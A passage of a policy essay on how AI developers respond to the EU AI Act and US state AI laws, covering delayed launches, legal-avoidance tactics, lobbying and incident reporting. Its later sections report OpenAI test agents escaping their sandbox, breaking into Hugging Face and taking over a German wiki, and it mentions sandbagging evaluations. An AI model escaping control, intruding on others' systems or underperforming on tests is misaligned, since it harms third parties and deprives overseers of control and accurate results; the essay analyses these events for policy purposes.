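The comparable model was Muse Glimmer, which Meta released on 10 August 2026 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that doesn't exclude Europeans. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes the model as multimodal. The AI Office had gained its power to impose fines eight days earlier, so the prospect of enforcement evidently did not stop Meta from offering this model to Europeans. But Glimmer is small enough to run on a laptop, and Meta might be more cautious with a larger model.

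The delay in bringing Meta's AI assistant to Europe seems to have served the law's purpose. McKay's *Meta's AI Assistant Expands to 41 European Countries with Limited Capabilities* reports that the assistant arrived after a long standoff with privacy authorities, was limited to chat in six languages, and had not been trained on EU users' data. Europeans waited longer and got fewer features, but the product avoided the practice regulators had questioned.

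In June 2026, Apple said it couldn't offer Siri AI on European iPhones and iPads because of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for large platforms. Yet Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* promised Europeans the same assistant on Macs and the Vision headset. The DMA's special duties cover the iPhone and iPad operating systems but not those of the Mac and Vision headset. Privacy law and the AI Act cover all four, so they can't explain the difference. *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) reports Apple's claim that regulators rejected every proposal it made for launching Siri AI while safely supporting rival assistants. The delay stops Apple from favouring its own new assistant on the iPhone, which fits the law's purpose, but it doesn't give rivals the access the law was meant to provide.

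A company may launch a product late in a region for reasons other than the law. Meta's Muse agent, which can manage a user's email and make bookings, launched in the United States on 8 September 2026, in Canada that month, in Britain in November and in EU app stores by 7 December. Vegvari (2026), in *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Expands to the European Union*, mentions the scrutiny Meta faces in Europe but gives no legal reason for the delay. The agent also reached Canada and Britain later than the United States, so an ordinary staggered launch could explain much of the EU delay.

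Only the retirement of the two Stable Diffusion image models was openly a response to the AI Act. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) quotes a notice in which the models' developer said it wanted to tidy up its range and "get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements". A company loses little by retiring old models. The other legal disputes concerned laws that already applied, so they are better evidence of how companies respond to regulators than of how companies anticipate the AI Act.

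Withholding a product from a market protects people there best when the danger is to the product's users. It is poor protection against cyberattacks or a model that escapes its developer's control, because a model that is unavailable in the EU can still do damage there.

### Arranging matters so that the rule does not apply

Legal scholars use the word "avoision" for conduct on the border between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, apply the idea to the AI Act. To count as avoision, conduct must comply with the letter of the Act, go against its intent and make economic sense. They cite estimates that compliance can cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, while the Act's largest fines reach 7 percent of global revenue. A company therefore has reason to avoid the Act's duties while staying within its wording.

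They sort the possibilities into three tiers, according to how much of the Act the company escapes.

| Tier | Example under the AI Act | Earlier example from another field |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: none of the Act applies | Put a person between the AI and the decision, then argue that the system isn't autonomous | Seed producers altered crops with radiation to stay outside EU rules on genetic modification |
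| Exemptions: some or all duties fall away | Call a model open source while restricting its licence or withholding documentation | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for research |
| Categories: lighter duties apply | Use a model trained above 10²⁵ operations to make a smaller one that stays below | Chrysler designed a car that counted as a light truck under environmental rules |

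Putting a person in charge of the decision may be what the public needs, if that person regularly overrules the system. But Yew and colleagues point out that people tend to rely too much on AI advice and repeat its errors. A reviewer who approves nearly everything changes the system's legal status without making it safer.

The open-source exemption offers the largest developers little. It waives some documentation duties but not the copyright policy or the training-data summary, and it does not cover models with systemic risk. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) made this point in September, when Meta had not decided whether to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3. No public evidence suggests that Meta publishes weights to gain the exemption. Its Llama 4 licence would also make the exemption hard to claim, because the Act requires a free and open-source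 licence that allows use, modification and distribution. In the thread *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, contributors to an open-source forum accused Meta of "open washing" and quoted the licence clause that excludes Europeans.

It is hard to prove that a developer made a smaller model to stay below a rule's threshold. Developers often use a large model to train a small one, a method called distillation. Meta made Muse Glimmer this way, and Hugging Face lists ordinary reasons for wanting such a model, including privacy and lower costs. A developer trying to avoid the rule might do the same work and give the same reasons. Lighter duties are appropriate if the small model is less dangerous, but the threshold fails when a model below it is nearly as capable as one above it.

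Yew and colleagues also include "sandbagging", in which a developer calibrates a model to do badly on tests so that it seems less capable than it is. They compare this to the devices Volkswagen installed to reduce its cars' emissions during testing. Sandbagging fits their definition poorly, because Volkswagen broke the law and a developer that rigged a test would struggle to argue that it had followed the letter of the Act. Sandbagging would do more harm than the other tactics, because regulators would be relying on false results.

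Most of the taxonomy is prediction. When it was published, the researchers had found little documented avoision under the AI Act, so they based their arguments mostly on other fields. No court had yet interpreted the Act, and courts might reject some of these tactics.

### References to the AI Act on Hugging Face

The largest body of evidence on how smaller developers have responded comes from Hugging Face. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues collected data on every public model, dataset and application created on the site up to 2 September 2026, a month after fines became possible. They searched about 4.2 million "cards" (the pages that describe each item), a million discussions and more than 70 million change records. Two people classified each match by hand. Many matches were false, because "AIA", one of the search terms, is also the code for the Arosi language.

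Only 1,394 cards referred to the Act, or about one in 3,000. The researchers also found 41 discussions and 132 records of changes.

| How the card refers to the AI Act | Cards | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claims compliance or says who is responsible | 1,129 | 81% |
| Offers material for understanding the Act | 137 | 10% |
| Offers a tool for compliance | 116 | 8% |
| Says that the Act, or part of it, does not apply | 9 | 0.6% |
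| Alleges a violation | 3 | 0.2% |

The largest group includes owners who say they comply, owners who classify their system under the Act, and owners who tell users that compliance is up to them. The study doesn't count these separately, so it can't show how many owners pass responsibility to users. Only nine owners denied that the Act applies. One of them relied on the threshold of 10²³ operations, which comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines, not the Act.

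Telling users that they are responsible resembles a tactic that Yew and colleagues call "finger-pointing", in which companies try to leave the heavier legal role to someone else. A notice on a card can't remove a provider's own duties, but it may be useful because businesses that use AI have their own duties and might not know it.

Honest confusion about the law could produce the same notices. Tao and colleagues examined 12 online tools that offer to check compliance with the AI Act. They ran six imaginary cases through eight of the tools, and the 48 reports often failed to establish what the Act covered or whether the user was a provider. They warn that such tools may lead users to wrongly believe they comply. One of the tools had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026, three months before the Act's general date of application, so many people were at least trying to find out what the law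 required.

A card that doesn't mention the Act is weak evidence of avoidance, because many items on the platform carry few or no duties under it, and a developer can publish a training-data summary without naming the law. The study also covers a single moment, so it can't show whether references to the Act increased as August 2026 approached. It does show that the written claims have little substance, since Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found that owners wrote more about who was responsible than about how anyone would comply.

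### Lobbying before a rule binds

Companies can lobby while withholding a product. In September 2024, two months after Axios reported Meta's decision to withhold multimodal models from the EU, a group including Meta, Ericsson and Spotify sent EU leaders an open letter. The group complained of "inconsistent regulatory decision making" and warned that Europe was becoming less competitive, according to GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws*. The letter concentrated on open-source and multimodal models, and Meta's own decision had provided an example of what Europeans could lose.

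On 3 July 2025, the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, made a more direct request in a letter asking the Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. They wanted the pause to cover both the duties for high-risk systems and those for general-purpose models, which were due to apply in less than a month. The Commission publicly refused the next day. The letter may still have contributed, along with the missing technical standards, to the later postponement of the high-risk duties.

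Mistral signed this letter and, within weeks, the EU code of practice. Signing both makes sense for a company that would like a delay but can't count on one.

The earlier example of preparation costs helps explain why companies lobby together. A company that would pay €3 million for late preparation saves an expected €300,000 if lobbying lowers the chance that the rule applies on time by ten percentage points. Forty such companies together save an expected €12 million, and signing a letter that asks for a delay costs almost nothing. Even if legislators refuse, talk of a delay can discourage other companies from preparing early.

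Companies serve a law's purpose when they give legislators information they need, such as that the standards for a duty do not exist. But the same letter that provides this information can also lead to the loss of a workable protection that nothing replaces, which defeats the law's purpose.

In the United States, much of the effort has gone into elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes separate state rules on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. The fund's first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own funds to support state candidates friendly to the AI industry. Such spending can discourage legislators elsewhere from proposing a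 law. Comparing conduct before and after a legal date would not detect this effect.

Some companies have used money or influence to support regulation. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 before it passed, and in February 2026 gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation. A company that already follows a practice loses little when a law requires competitors to follow it too, so self-interest and concern about safety can both explain this support. Anthropic had been less certain about SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024. It first asked for weaker enforcement powers, and after legislators amended the bill, it wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

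OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but supported Illinois's audit law two years later. In between, in August 2025, it asked California to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed the EU code or a similar federal agreement. This would have spared companies duplicate work, but it could have left the public with less information, because the code, unlike SB 53, lets companies keep their full safety frameworks confidential. California did not accept the EU code as a substitute.

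## If powerful AI arrives before enforcement does

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. The AI Office was days away from gaining its enforcement powers, so the break-in was an unplanned test of what a duty achieves while nobody can enforce it. It also added to a larger worry that if AI becomes far more powerful within a few years, some duties may not yet have taken effect when people need them most.

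### Who had to be told

OpenAI was already subject to three sets of rules on reporting incidents.

| Rule | Position in July 2026 | Time allowed for a report | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Binding, but enforceable only from 2 August | "Without undue delay" | OpenAI notified the Commission |
| EU code of practice | OpenAI had signed, and the promised year of leniency was still running | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | The same notice probably served |
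| SB 53 | Binding and enforceable since January | 15 days | California said no report was due |

Of the two authorities, only California could already punish a failure to report, but its law didn't require a report. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of the state's Office of Emergency Services said that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Most of the incidents SB 53 covers involve death or injury, and KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that the law also excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

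The AI Act may not have required a report either. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that it probably didn't, because the Act exempts research and its reporting duty covers only providers of models already on the market. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that an unreleased research model was mainly responsible. But the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, points out that a model already available in Europe also took part, so OpenAI's ordinary duties applied. OpenAI notified the EU even though it could reasonably have argued that it didn't have to.

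高 reported Brando Benifei's complaint that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Commission officials gave a conflicting account. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that they told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission privately before their incidents became public. Benifei may simply not have known about a private briefing.

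The officials gave no date for the briefing. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI identified itself on 21 July. If OpenAI learned of its role only after Hugging Face's announcement, any notice it gave before its own announcement met the code's five-day limit.

But OpenAI could hardly have kept this incident quiet, because Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to the police. Incidents that outsiders don't know about are a better test of a reporting duty, and OpenAI's record on those is weaker. Its agents also took over a disused German website in the spring of 2026. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks before the company said anything publicly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI confirmed the takeover on 5 September.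 Two days later, a Commission spokesperson said that OpenAI had sent a report but wouldn't say when, as Rabiega wrote in *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. Without that date, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI sent the report because of the duty or because of the publicity.

### California's suit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco under two general laws. The state's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares.

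The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored warning signs for weeks, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about how strictly it controlled such tests. It also accuses the company of answering subpoenas mostly with information already public.

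OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Many of the others may have been minor, but the state learned the total only after it started investigating.

OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The company said it had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. A court has yet to test the state's allegations.

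Bonta wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, make it give up any profits from the alleged violations, and penalize each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for both defendants, the penalty would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently, for example by the number of customers misled. Either way, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalty.

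The suit shows that a developer can face serious legal action over conduct that the AI laws don't yet reach or can't yet punish. The two laws named on the complaint's first page aren't specific to AI and were already in force. SB 53 could still play a part, since it requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks and the Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful practices. But Bonta sued almost four months after the break-in became public, and general laws like these mostly work after something has gone wrong.

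### The argument from short timelines

A sceptic could argue that laws with long lead times are worth little, because laws change what companies do only when someone enforces them, and transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, may arrive before enforcement begins. On this view, people worried about AI should put their effort elsewhere.

People close to the summer's events have made parts of this case. Küsters credits OpenAI and Hugging Face for disclosing what they did, but calls such willingness to disclose "a weak foundation for a security regime". Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover these incidents. The California complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control "in the very near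 term". More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter calling for slower development.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for a pause so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the idea, according to Soares. A European Commission spokesperson replied that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards.

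Others reply that passing a law early helps even if its first version is weak, because regulators and companies start learning sooner. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would "very roughly" have sped up state AI policy by two years. Nathan Calvin of Encode said California could have used the time to start setting up mandatory audits. An existing law is also easier to amend than a new one is to pass. The governor's office says it designed SB 53 to be updated as threats change, and OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, now wants California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

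A simple formula shows how much the sceptic has to prove. Let an enforced law be worth 1, let e be the value of its early effects alone, and let q be the probability that transformative AI arrives before enforcement. The law's expected value is then

q × e + (1 − q)

| Probability that AI arrives first (q) | Early effects worth 0.1 | Early effects worth 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
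| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.46 |

The law loses most of its value only if powerful AI is very likely to arrive before enforcement and the law's effects before then are nearly worthless. Even then, effort should go elsewhere only if the alternative, such as a negotiated pause, is worth more after accounting for its own chance of failing. The early effects could also do harm if published frameworks persuaded the public that a danger was under control when it wasn't.

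### Which early effects would matter in a crisis

Published documents are the most common early effect and probably the least useful in an emergency. An official can't learn from a company's framework what its newest model is doing that week. But a court can compare a company's public promises with its conduct. California's claim that OpenAI misled the public relies on public safety assurances, though not necessarily on documents that any AI law required.

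Internal processes and staff would matter much more, because someone inside the company would have to notice the problem and have the authority to stop the work. At OpenAI, an internal team saw in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet, and a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI later accepted that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

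The staff may also have lacked support from executives. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) relays a New York Times report that two employees had told executives the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move quickly so the models could be released on time. The employees were anonymous, but the Times had seen some of the messages. Nothing public shows whether the EU code or SB 53 had changed any of these processes. If they had, the changes didn't stop the executives from prioritizing the release date.

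Information has reached governments, though unevenly. Developers now have a place to send it in both the EU and California. In November 2025 the Commission published a form for reporting serious incidents and said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. California's Office of Emergency Services shares the incident reports it receives with legislators, according to CalMatters (2025). But Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

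The AI Office couldn't yet demand access to the models themselves, so access depended on the company. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to its cybersecurity features, while Anthropic had held four or five meetings with the Commission without discussing access, Reuters reported. A Commission spokesperson said that once the office had its powers, it would make sure it got access to Anthropic's Mythos model if needed, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

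OpenAI's offer looks like anticipatory compliance, but OpenAI was also seeking business from European governments and benefited from the contrast with its rival Anthropic. The EU waited three months for access to Anthropic's most powerful model, which would be a long time for a government that needed to understand a dangerous model quickly.

An outside investigation also depended on OpenAI's permission. Researchers from two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, could examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular behaviour in May. They agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The AI Office can now require access for its own evaluations, and Illinois's law will give auditors a right to unredacted material from 2028.

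Decisions to hold back a model or add safeguards would matter most in a crisis, because they reduce the danger even if no government acts. They are also the rarest early effect. No developer has publicly said it held back a frontier model because of the catastrophic-risk duties in the AI Act, SB 53 or the later state laws. OpenAI paused an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment, at least a day before announcing the Hugging Face break-in. It has also promised more isolated tests, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. OpenAI was responding to accidents in both cases, and would have had good reason to take the same steps without any AI law.

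### Whether AI or the deadlines will come first

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the AI Office could not enforce the duties for general-purpose models until August 2026, more than five years later. California was much faster. A legislator introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, and it became enforceable less than a year later, three months after the governor signed it. California's process was longer if counted from SB 1047, the earlier bill over which much of the debate had already happened.

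In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI said it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a system would not itself be transformative AI, but it could speed up the work of building it. The table lists OpenAI's target alongside the upcoming deadlines.

| Date | What begins | Distance from OpenAI's target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act; Illinois's disclosure statements and incident reports | 14 months before |
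| 2 August 2027 | EU duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | 7 months before |
| 2 December 2027 | EU duties for high-risk systems in listed uses | 3 months before |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois's safety frameworks and audits | 2 months before |
| March 2028 | OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher | – |
| 2 August 2028 | EU duties for high-risk systems in regulated products | 5 months after |

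Most of the deadlines come before OpenAI's target date, and the two laws that matter most for frontier models, the AI Act and SB 53, are already enforceable. Going by these dates, the sceptic's second premise is false for most laws already passed. OpenAI may miss its target, which would give regulators more time, or a competitor might reach it sooner.

Powerful AI is much more likely to arrive before enforcement when a law has not been proposed yet. A law proposed in December 2026 that moved as slowly as the AI Act would become enforceable in about March 2032. One that moved as fast as SB 53 would be enforceable by the end of 2027. The choice between a slow, comprehensive law and a quick, narrow one could therefore determine whether the law is enforceable before powerful AI arrives.

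Regulators are also less prepared than the legal dates suggest. The AI Office had its powers for four months without opening a formal case, and its unit for evaluating models started with 36 people. In Illinois, the audit requirement starts in January 2028, so the first auditors' reports could easily come after March 2028. Regulators need time to investigate and give the company a chance to respond, and AI models may improve considerably in the meantime.

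The laws' duties also depend heavily on a model's release, but an automated researcher could do most of its work inside the company that built it. European officials say that a provider's duties begin when it starts its main training run, but that reading is disputed. SB 53 covers internal use through the risk summaries that large developers regularly send to the state. Sending these summaries may be the most relevant duty if AI research becomes automated, but they are confidential, and a model could change a great deal between one summary and the next.

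### What would last under competitive pressure

The best objection to any list of early effects is that companies have mostly done the cheap things, and may abandon even these in a race. Writing a framework costs far less than delaying a product. The Times's account of OpenAI, in which executives reportedly chose the release date over better monitoring, fits this view, as do the broken promises to pause. Anthropic dropped its commitment in February 2026, and the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned theirs, KQED reported. If companies behave this way while their models are worth billions, they may take greater risks when being first seems worth far more.

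Early compliance can build habits and contacts that a government could use in an emergency. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure in July, members of Congress proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or slow dangerous models, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026). Officials with that power would still need to know which models existed, what they could do and whom to call at the company. A developer that already reports incidents and sends risk summaries would have much of this information ready. But it might not reach those officials, because the American reports go to a state office and the bill would give the power to a federal department.

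The sceptic is probably right about restraint but wrong about communication. A company in a race saves months by skipping a pause, but it saves almost no time by refusing to answer a regulator, and refusing can bring a fine. Early compliance is therefore more likely to give governments information than to make companies cautious. That information protects people only if a government has the power and staff to act on it. Companies also still have a reason to leave out the worst news, as the gap between 27 and 80 incidents suggests.

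This favours repairing the existing laws over abandoning them, at least where the repair is quick. Küsters wants the Commission to use the code of practice or separate guidance to explain how developers should report serious incidents during pre-release tests. Harshvardhan Pandit suggested to Soares that regulators spell out which safeguards they could demand, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its developer fixes a problem. Neither step would require the EU to pass another AI Act.
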